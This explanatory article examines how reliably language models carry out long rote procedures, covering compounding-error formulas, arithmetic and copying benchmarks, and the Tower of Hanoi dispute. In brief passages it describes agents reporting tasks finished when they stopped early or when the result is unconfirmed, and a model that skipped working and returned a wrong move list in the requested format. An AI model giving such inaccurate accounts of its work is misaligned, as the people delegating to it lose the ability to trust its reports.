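# How reliably language models carry out long routine procedures, and what that means for delegating work to them

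## Rote procedures and how language models carry them out

A rote procedure is a task whose every step follows from instructions written in advance, so it requires accuracy but no judgement. Examples include adding a column of figures, copying customer records from one system to another, and making the same change in each of several thousand program files. Offices depend on such work, and businesses now give some of it to language models, the kind of AI behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

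The idea of a rote procedure is older than the electronic computer. Logicians call such a procedure an "effective" or "mechanical" method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces the desired result in a finite number of steps, a person could follow it with only paper and pencil, and following it takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The abstract computing machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 idealised the work of people employed as "computers", thousands of whom did calculations by rote in business, government and research.

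The condition about the result requires the method to yield it only "if carried out without error". An employer who gives ten thousand ledger entries to a language model cannot assume, as a logician can, that there will be no errors.

### Planning and execution

Few real assignments are entirely rote. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning a long task, which means deciding which steps to take and in what order, from execution, which means carrying them out. Its example is a program that books flights. The plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, then apply any discounts, then choose by cost and travel time. Executing it means looking up each piece of information and combining it with what came before. Planning and execution also both require knowing how each kind of step works. A clerk who doesn't know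 that brackets in a ledger mean money going out will get the balance wrong, however careful they are.

In a rote procedure, whoever wrote the instructions has already done the planning. If the instructions are sound and the result is still wrong, the error came from execution or from faulty background knowledge. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected execution because it looks mundane. People who have learned a task usually do it reliably and get better with practice, but language models come with no guarantee of correctness. The researchers hypothesize that even a model with a perfect plan and perfect knowledge would make a mistake somewhere in a long enough task.

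### What a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or short strings of digits and punctuation. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred rounds.

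Each round passes through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms the numbers from the layer below. Most current models are transformers. Their "attention" mechanism lets them draw on the most relevant parts of their input (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Training on very large amounts of data sets the strengths of the connections between layers, and nobody writes the rules of addition into them.

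The developer fixes the number of layers when designing the model, which normally limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence to produce a single token. The limit is the same for "two plus two" as for the sum of four hundred invoices. A model can perform more operations in sequence by producing more tokens. If it writes intermediate results before its answer, it can use them in later rounds. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. A thinking model is one that its developer has trained to reason in writing at length. Users of some current models can't turn thinking off. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the Amazon cloud service's page describing that Anthropic model, lists thinking as always on, with only the level of effort adjustable by the customer.

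A model's context window is the text it can draw on while producing a reply. Instructions, documents, earlier messages, written reasoning and the reply itself must all fit into it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of the company's developer documentation, likens it to working memory. In late November 2026 the window of Claude Fable 5.2 held a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 for that model. Both companies cap a single reply at 128,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a line, a ledger of 100,000 lines would fill such a window by itself. A model that wrote a five-token balance for each line would reach the reply cap after about 25,000 lines. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, a problem known as context rot.

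### Ten ledger entries, four ways

Take a ledger with an opening balance of zero and ten entries, with payments out in brackets. The instructions are to add or subtract each amount in turn and report the closing balance. (Sinha and colleagues built their experiments on a running sum much like this one.)

| Entry | Amount | Correct balance | Balance after one slip at entry 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 418 | 418 | 418 |
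| 2 | (75) | 343 | 343 |
| 3 | 260 | 603 | 603 |
| 4 | (132) | 471 | 471 |
| 5 | 89 | 560 | 560 |
| 6 | (247) | 313 | 323 |
| 7 | 506 | 819 | 829 |
| 8 | (64) | 755 | 765 |
| 9 | 175 | 930 | 940 |
| 10 | (318) | 612 | 622 |

A model can answer at once, producing 612 straight after the question. It then has to do all the arithmetic in the computation for one token or a few. If its vocabulary splits numbers into digits, it has to write the 6 first, even though the 6 depends on carries from columns it hasn't written yet. A mistake at any point in the sum is hard to detect, because a wrong answer of 622 has the same form as 612 and the model has written no working to check.

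The model can also write out the balance at each step (418, 343, 603 and so on, as in the column of correct balances). Each step then takes one lookup and one small sum. The model can still misread 247 as 274, miss a borrow when subtracting, skip a line, or copy the last balance wrongly into its answer. In the table's right-hand column, it has subtracted 247 from 560 and written 323. The next four sums are correct, but they build on that mistake, so all four balances are ten too high. Because the working is written out, a checker who goes through it line by line will find the slip at entry 6.

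The model can also leave the adding to a program. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call on, such as a database, a file editor or an interpreter that runs code. With an interpreter, the model writes a few lines of code to read the amounts and sum them, and the computer runs the code and returns the answer as text. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems* (2025), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues for this using a one-line function that counts the letter r in a string. He estimates that a model able to count the letters unaided would cost about a million times as much per string as the function.

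When a model writes a program to do the arithmetic, mistakes can still occur in the code or in how the model uses it. For example, the code might skip any amount it cannot interpret as a plain number, and so leave out everything in brackets. It would then print 1,448, the sum of the receipts alone, every time anyone ran it. The model might also miscopy an amount if it retypes the ten amounts into the program instead of having the program open the file. Sinha and colleagues add that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that the model must also call the right tool reliably.

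The remaining way is to work as an agent. A model by itself handles one prompt and stops. Hugging Face's glossary for developers, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), describes it as having no memory between calls and no loop. The loop comes from a harness, the software around the model that calls it, runs the tools it requests, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. Many writers use "scaffold" or "scaffolding" for much the same thing. The model and harness together make an agent. With the ledger, an agent might open the file, read a row, write the new balance beside it and move on to the next row, taking a turn for each action.

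An agent working on real files can make all the mistakes described so far, as well as new ones. It can enter a balance in the wrong row, post an entry twice because the connection dropped just after the first posting and it retried, or stop at row eight and report the job finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that agents change their environment as they work, so mistakes "can propagate and compound". A chatbot's wrong total stays in the chat until somebody uses it, but an agent may already have entered it in the company's books.

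In practice, models mix these methods. A thinking model may treat a sum as easy and write very little before answering. An agent may use programs for most of its work. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes models that write code to chain several tool calls together, so that only the code's output enters the context window. The model then doesn't have to copy every row, but an odd-looking row never enters its context unless the code includes it in the output.

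### Why a program repeats a step exactly and a model may not

A spreadsheet subtracts 247 from 560 the same way in the millionth row as in the first, and it gets the same answer. Its bugs repeat just as consistently, which makes them easier to find.

For each token, a language model produces a set of probabilities, and the software picks a token at random according to them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favors the most likely token; at zero, it always picks that token. Even if the right digit has a probability of 99.9 percent, sampling at an ordinary temperature will occasionally produce a different one. Customers cannot always set the temperature to zero; on AWS, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only a temperature of 1.0.

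Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, traces this remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, and the remainder is lost before the next addition. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. How busy the server is can therefore change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. In thinking models, a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Thinking Machines has written routines that remove the effect but are somewhat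 slower. A model that runs on them can still make mistakes, but it will repeat them each time it is given the same input.

For long procedures, it probably matters more that the text a model works from is different at every step. A program applies the same instruction to row 9,000 as to row 1, but a model processes row 9,000 with different and usually much longer text before it, all of which can affect what it writes next.

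Ledgers also contain many rows that look alike. A program can find row 4,117 by its number, but a model's attention depends partly on position and partly on resemblance. The same supplier may appear forty times, with 1,260 in May and 1,620 in June, and the model can use the wrong month's amount even if its arithmetic is correct.

A program keeps a running total in a fixed place in memory until an instruction changes it. Unless a tool has saved it elsewhere, a model's running total exists only as text in the context window, where it can be lost. When a conversation approaches the window's limit, Anthropic's software can replace the earlier part with a summary, a process the company calls compaction. If the summary records "entries processed through June" but omits the total, the model has to reconstruct the figure or make one up. On some older Claude models, the software also removes the written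 reasoning from previous turns, so a subtotal that appeared only in that reasoning is lost by the next turn.

### Which errors count, and who would notice them

Step accuracy is the probability that a model does one step correctly, given the state before that step. Task accuracy is the probability that it completes the whole task without a mistake. The ledger with the slip shows why both measures are necessary. Nine in ten of its steps are correct, because each sum after the slip adds correctly to a wrong balance, but the task has still failed. A task succeeds only if every step is correct, so even when the chance of error per step is small, the chance of failure grows with the length of the task.

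Most figures for either measure come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers and researchers use to compare models. Bengio and colleagues caution that benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because controlled tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

The slip at entry 6 is a carried-forward error, meaning that later steps build on it. If the job had been to copy the ten amounts into another sheet, writing 257 for 247 would have been a local error, affecting only one row. A carried-forward error does more damage than a local one, but it can also be easier to catch. A closing balance of 622 won't match the bank's 612, while a wrong digit in a copied telephone number may go unnoticed for years.

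A silent error produces no warning and leaves the output looking normal. When a program halts because someone typed the letter O instead of a zero, the error is not silent, because the program's owner finds out. An agent's report of its work can differ greatly from the actual result. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent whose last message reads "Your flight has been booked." The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database, and a customer who reads only the message can't tell whether it does.

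Delegation means handing over a task with little or no human checking between its steps. In bookkeeping, for example, a supervisor can delegate hardly any of the task by checking every balance, or nearly all of it by receiving only the closing figure. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, pushes people towards the latter, whether or not they intend it.

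Whether a business can safely delegate a rote procedure depends on how often the model carries it out exactly and whether anyone would notice when it doesn't. If a model got one entry in a hundred wrong, but the monthly comparison with the bank statement always exposed the errors, the owner might spend an afternoon correcting them. Another model might get only one entry in ten thousand wrong, but in a field that nobody checks, so the errors would stay in the records until an auditor happened to find them.

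## What theory says about long exact tasks

According to complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, a language model can work out only so much without writing anything down. Once it writes down its steps, the question is how a small chance of error at each step adds up over thousands of steps.

### Why long procedures need written steps

A clerk has five files in five drawers and a list of instructions, each of which swaps the contents of two drawers. To find out where every file ends up, the clerk can work through the list one swap at a time. There are 120 possible arrangements of the files, and each swap turns one arrangement into another. This is an example of a finite automaton, a system with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. Every step is trivial, but its result depends on where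 the earlier swaps left the files.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so when it answers without writing out steps, it can perform no more operations in sequence on a list of ten thousand swaps than on a list of ten. Theorists model this limit with circuits whose depth stays constant however long the input is. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC0. The drawer problem lies outside TC0 if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds.

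Theory doesn't rule out a model that totals a ledger in a single answer. The order of the entries doesn't affect the total, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can add a whole column at once. The difficulty arises in procedures like the drawers, where the effect of each instruction depends on the state that earlier instructions produced.

Written reasoning removes the limit. The model can write the arrangement after each swap, and then it only ever has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps:

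| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to n | Any finite automaton, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It covers almost any procedure an office would write down.

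Merrill and Sabharwal proved the positive results by designing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To work out what is on the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

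The proofs assume that the transformer calculates with numbers whose length in digits grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. They also assume an idealised form of attention, in which each attention head divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. Each position can attend only to earlier positions, and the rescaling of numbers between layers is slightly more general than usual. The proofs of what transformers cannot do need only the first assumption. In their August survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) also list a newer proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind in real models, can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write. They add that nobody has proved TC0 to be smaller than P, so the claim that some procedures in P are impossible without written steps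 remains a conjecture.

Even under those assumptions, the theorems prove only that suitable connection strengths exist, and training may not find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider relating such results to the behavior of trained models a central challenge for the field. The number of steps also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for checking whether a chain of links connects two points, as a compliance officer might do with company ownership, takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input length. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that means writing on the order of 100 million tokens, hundreds of times the most that current models can write in one reply.

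Every lookup in the proofs is also exact. A real model has some chance of reading the wrong row each time, so it is more likely to make an error somewhere in a procedure with thousands of written steps than in a short one.

### How a small error rate compounds

Suppose a model does each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps, and nobody corrects its mistakes. The chance that it gets two steps right is p × p, and its task accuracy, the chance that it gets all n steps right, is pⁿ.

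The horizon length H is the number of steps at which task accuracy has fallen to a chosen level s. Setting p to the power H equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

which is the formula that Sinha and colleagues derive. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is nearly the same as −(1 − p), so for s = 50% the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long.

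| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 99% | Chance of 10,000 perfect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 6,930 | 100 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 69,300 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 693,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

A model that makes one mistake in ten thousand steps will make at least one mistake in nearly two out of three jobs of that length. Researchers usually set s at 50%, which overstates how long a task an employer can safely delegate. An employer who wants 99 perfect ledgers out of 100 can give this model only about 100 entries at a time. To get that reliability over 10,000 entries, the employer would need a model that makes one mistake in a million.

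### Doomed, or about to take off

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula (1 − e)ⁿ to argue that language models are "doomed". In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), his slides for a lecture at Harvard, e is the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers, and (1 − e)ⁿ is the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct. This probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, and LeCun says the problem is not fixable without a major redesign. He was still making the argument in September 2025. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide that adds the qualification "assuming independence of errors", which the Harvard version lacked.

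Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion from the same algebra that progress can seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. Raising step accuracy from 97.9% to 98.9% doubles the 50% horizon from 32 steps to 64, and the next doubling takes only about half a percentage point more. If a worker's value depends on how long a job they can finish, short tests understate the value of these improvements.

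The two arguments are compatible. LeCun considers longer and longer tasks at a fixed error rate, while Sinha and colleagues fix the success rate and let the model improve. A model with any fixed error rate will fail at a long enough task, but models may still complete the tasks people want done if developers can keep bringing the error rate down.

A common objection to LeCun is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the tokens in a text into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the rest, which the surrounding words nearly determine. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Their formula multiplies two terms:

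(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others. If k grows only as the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, far more slowly than in LeCun's formula. If k stops growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions, reliability levels off.

Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody had measured the three quantities together on one benchmark. Their account also fits essays better than ledgers. An essay has many acceptable next words, but after "560 minus 247 equals" only 313 is correct. Every new ledger row adds at least one amount that the model must fetch from the right place, so k grows in proportion to n. The formula then returns to exponential decay, with a lower error rate per token, so LeCun's argument is strongest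 for rote procedures.

### Steps that differ and errors that cluster

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the system never recovers from an error.

Steps in real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 ledger rows are clean and the model gets each right with probability 99.999%, while the other 100 are smudged or oddly formatted and it gets each right with probability 99%. The chance of a perfect run is 33%. Using the average error rate for every row gives the same figure to the nearest percent, so the formula is nearly as accurate when steps are unequal, as long as the average comes from a realistic mix. Using the error rate from clean rows alone would have given an estimate of 90%.

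It is worse if the error rate changes as the task goes on. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat pⁿ as a baseline only and give a general form, in which each step t has its own hazard rate λₜ, the chance that the run fails there given that it hasn't failed before:

task accuracy = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

If the hazard rate climbs steadily from one in ten thousand at the first step to three in ten thousand at the last of 10,000 steps, the chance of success is about 14%, compared with 37% if the rate stayed constant. Someone who measured the model over only the first few hundred steps would miss the increase.

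Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as tasks went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones. This effect can't reduce the number of perfect runs, since it begins only after a run's first mistake. But step accuracy averaged over all runs includes steps taken after a mistake, so using that average as p in pⁿ predicts too few perfect runs.

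In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) give a different reason to doubt a constant error rate. They argue that on long repetitive tasks, a wrong token appears when small errors in the attention mechanism accumulate past a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, which they interpret as a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though it fit some cases less well. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have different parameters. But if there is a threshold, noise below it doesn't change the output, so error-free results on short tasks are weak evidence of reliability on long ones.

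Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose that half of a firm's client files are tidy and a model gets 99.999% of steps right on them, while the other half are messy and it gets 99.9% right. The average error rate is about one in two thousand steps. If each file takes 10,000 steps, pⁿ predicts that 0.6% of files will be perfect at that average rate. In fact 45% will be, because about nine in ten tidy files come out perfect and almost no messy ones do. A single misunderstanding can also concentrate errors. A model that misreads what brackets mean in one ledger out of a hundred may get thousands of rows wrong in that ledger and none in the other ninety-nine.

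Clustering therefore makes perfect runs more common than the formula predicts for a given average error rate, and bad runs worse. Similarly, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that long runs tend to go well or derail badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what sets off the derailment. An employer's average over many jobs may therefore describe hardly any of them. The survey calls independent compounding a useful null model, meaning a baseline to compare data with, and not a confirmed law.

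### Catching errors before they count

Suppose now that something catches a fraction c of the errors and repairs them before they do harm. It might be the model rereading its work, a program that tests each result, or a person. The chance of an uncaught error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), so that

task accuracy = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

and the horizon becomes about 1/(1 − c) times as long. Catching half the errors only doubles it. Catching 90% multiplies it by ten, and the model with 99.99% step accuracy then completes 10,000 steps perfectly 90% of the time instead of 37%. The curve is still exponential, so LeCun's limit survives in principle, but it may lie far beyond the length of any real job.

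The value of c can be low when a model has no outside help. *ReflectPO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to recover from mistakes, reports a preliminary experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on conversations that required many tool calls. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which steps were wrong. Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps, which would lengthen its horizon by about 23%. Larger models may do much better, and these tasks also required judgement, so the figure is only a rough guide to rote work.

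The value of c varies with the kind of error. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but they flagged a plausible wrong value, which is the silent error in a ledger, in only 59%.

A checker's speed matters as well as its vigilance. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about six in ten survive. The formula for c gives nearly the same survival rate. Repair is five times as likely as failure at each step, so it comes first in five cases out of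 six, which makes c about 83%. If contamination became irreversible at 25% per step, perhaps because the agent released payments as it went, the same checker would repair only half the errors in time.

A checker can also do harm by "correcting" entries that were right. Suppose a model has 99.99% step accuracy, and a checker catches 90% of its errors but wrongly changes one correct entry in every ten thousand. The checker adds slightly more errors than it removes, and the chance of 10,000 perfect steps falls from 37% to 33%. The better the model, the fewer false corrections it takes to make checking counterproductive. Adding a second check that also catches 90% would raise the share of errors caught to 99% if the two checks were independent. But checkers often share the worker's information, as Wang and colleagues point out, and two readers of the same misleading summary may miss the same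 errors.

Exact checks at intervals help much more. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, a model that had to restart a 10,000-step task after every failed run would need about 22,000 attempts on average. If it could compare its balance with a trusted figure every 100 steps and redo only the failed block, each block would take 1.1 attempts on average, and the whole job would take about 11% more steps than a run without mistakes. This method requires trusted figures. A bank statement supplies them for a cash account, but many procedures have nothing comparable.

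### When one error does not spoil the rest

The formulas so far count a run with one mistake as a failure, which is reasonable for a running balance. If the errors are local, as in copying addresses from one system to another, the number of wrong items may be a more useful measure. Its expected value is n(1 − p), even when errors cluster.

At 99.99% step accuracy, 10,000 copied addresses will contain one wrong address on average. If the errors are independent, about 37% of such jobs will have no errors, 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more. The same model keeping a running balance over 10,000 entries would write about 3,700 wrong balances on average, because each slip shifts every later balance (ignoring rare cases where two slips cancel out). Once someone finds the slip, a single adjustment can correct thousands of balances, whereas each wrong address has to be corrected separately.

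The gap between the two measures widens as jobs get longer. At 99.9% accuracy per address, a model copying 10,000 addresses gets about 9,990 of them right and almost never produces a perfect list. In a mailing, that means about ten misaddressed letters, but if the list is part of a filing that a regulator will reject over any mistake, the model will fail nearly every time.

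## Tests of arithmetic, copying and puzzles

Multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper takes nine single-digit multiplications, some carrying and an addition. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on multiplying numbers with up to five digits, without giving them worked examples. ChatGPT got 55% of the three-digit by three-digit problems right, and GPT-4 got 59%. With longer numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

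### Long multiplication and addition

Dziri and colleagues trained an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it had practised but still failed at larger ones. Including the full working in the training examples did not change that, and neither did training the model long after its scores had levelled off. One of these longer runs cost $50,000.

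Their explanation is that the models match fragments they have seen before instead of learning the procedure. They drew each calculation as a graph of small operations and counted how often its fragments occurred in the training data. Fragments of problems the model solved occurred much more often than fragments of problems it got wrong. This is only a correlation, but the pattern of right and wrong digits also supports their explanation. In 347 × 268 = 92,996, the last digit depends only on 7 × 8, and a rough estimate gives the first. The digits between them depend on all the partial products and carries. A model can learn shortcuts for the first and last digits, and the researchers confirmed that their models did.

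Later work has mostly supported them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 study in which models struggled most with the middle digits, and another in which models could find the first digit but not the last, even though the last takes only one multiplication.

Newer models can do only a little more without writing out their working. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right this way, but even the most capable still have to write out their working for five-digit ones.

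Language models find addition much easier than multiplication or division. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), almost all the models sorted numbers perfectly, and they did very well at addition with or without extended reasoning. On multiplication and division, no model without extended reasoning scored above 60% on a scale based on how close the answer was. Models that used extended reasoning did better, but they wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. At that rate, a reply of 128,000 tokens has room for between four and 25 multiplications. Models working unaided are therefore far better suited to a ledger that needs only addition than to one that also requires currency conversion.

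Retrying helps, but less than it would if all problems were equally hard for the model. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes multiplication in base 7, which uses the ordinary procedure but unfamiliar times tables. R1-14B, a small thinking model, got 14% of six-digit problems right on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. With a 14% chance on every attempt at every problem, it would have solved 99% of them. The model must therefore fail on some problems almost every time. Retrying also requires the user to recognise the right answer among up to 32 candidates, which an office doing the calculation for the first time may not be able to do.

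None of these tests covers long multiplication by the thinking models of late 2026, so the results may understate what the best current models can do.

### Copying

Models make mistakes even in copying, which involves no arithmetic. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tests models on copying data into program code, gives several reasons. Training rewards likely text, which does not guarantee exact copying. Developers also train models to be helpful and concise, so a model may summarise or restructure a long list when the user wanted all of it.

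*When Copying Is Hard* (2026) measured how often models reproduced passages exactly:

| Model | Contracts | Literature | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42% | 80% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 56% | 77% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 77% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to use a copying aid | 96% | 94% | 98% |

The first two models are small and cheap, and the strongest closed models of late 2026 are missing. Still, DeepSeek V4-Pro is a large recent model, and it failed on nearly half the contract passages. Some of those failures may be trivial, because exact-match scoring counts a lost comma the same as a lost clause. The last row is encouraging because Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, beat all the others with training and software that controls its copying.

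Contracts may be hard to copy because they are repetitive. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. Qwen3.5, asked to copy a string of 300 b's, wrote 79,984 characters. A model could copy text by finding where the last few characters it wrote appear in the source, then writing whatever comes next. Those characters usually appear only once in random text, but in a run of b's they appear almost everywhere, so they don't show how much is left to copy.

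Text that repeats with small changes, like most ledgers, falls between those extremes. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on strings of 1,000 a's and b's. Each string repeated a block of four to ten letters, with between 2% and 30% of the letters flipped at random. A copy counted as correct only if all 1,000 letters matched. The researchers concluded that leading models struggle to copy, though they had switched thinking off for Qwen and set it low for Gemini. An office has little reason to use a model to copy a file, because a one-line program does it perfectly. The danger is in jobs where the model retypes data as part of another task and nobody thinks of the retyping as a step.

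### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test of a long exact procedure uses the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk from a pile and never placing it on a smaller one. Anyone who knows the method can solve the puzzle without making any decisions. Before the largest of n disks can move, the other n − 1 must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again to sit on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 31 for five and 255 for eight.

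In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to the thinking models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to write out the complete list of moves without tools, and a simulator checked each move against the rules. A solution longer than the minimum still counted. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens.

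Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon after failed every time. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. In the eight-disk failures, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255. As the models approached the size at which they always failed, they began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left.

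The researchers then put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, as a short recursive program, so that the models only had to carry it out. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Providing the method also brought no real improvement on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle about swapping two rows of counters. But those instructions describe a search with backtracking, so the models still had to find the solution. The Hanoi result is therefore better evidence about rote work. It suggests that the models were not failing for lack of a plan. Sinha and colleagues base their argument about execution on the same distinction between having a plan and carrying it out.

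### The dispute over the results

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models were running out of room. At about ten tokens a move, the lists grow quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
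| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens is too short for a 13-disk solution, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped every puzzle with more than 12 disks from their revised version. But an eight-disk solution uses only 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that most models' accuracy collapsed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early.

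A June 2025 blog post, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, offers some evidence for that. It reran the Hanoi test and found that from nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. This probably explains much of the drop in written reasoning on large puzzles, but not the failures at seven and eight disks. The post treats the behaviour as good judgement, but it could be a problem for someone who had delegated the job, because the wrong list arrives in exactly the format requested.

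*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often shuffling disks back and forth without breaking a rule or making progress. The test used only one model, with ten trials at each size, and a model that resumes in the middle must also work out which part of the solution comes next. Even so, the results make it hard to blame the failures on output length.

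The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues have since confined their analysis to smaller cases. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

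On solvable versions, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could move 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The long version can be solved by repeating one routine, in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back, so the solver only has to remember who is left. In the Tower of Hanoi, the position of every disk matters, and the next move depends on where the solver is in a nested sequence. Together, the puzzles suggest that how long a procedure a model can complete depends heavily on how much it has to keep track of, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to whether it can do a job.

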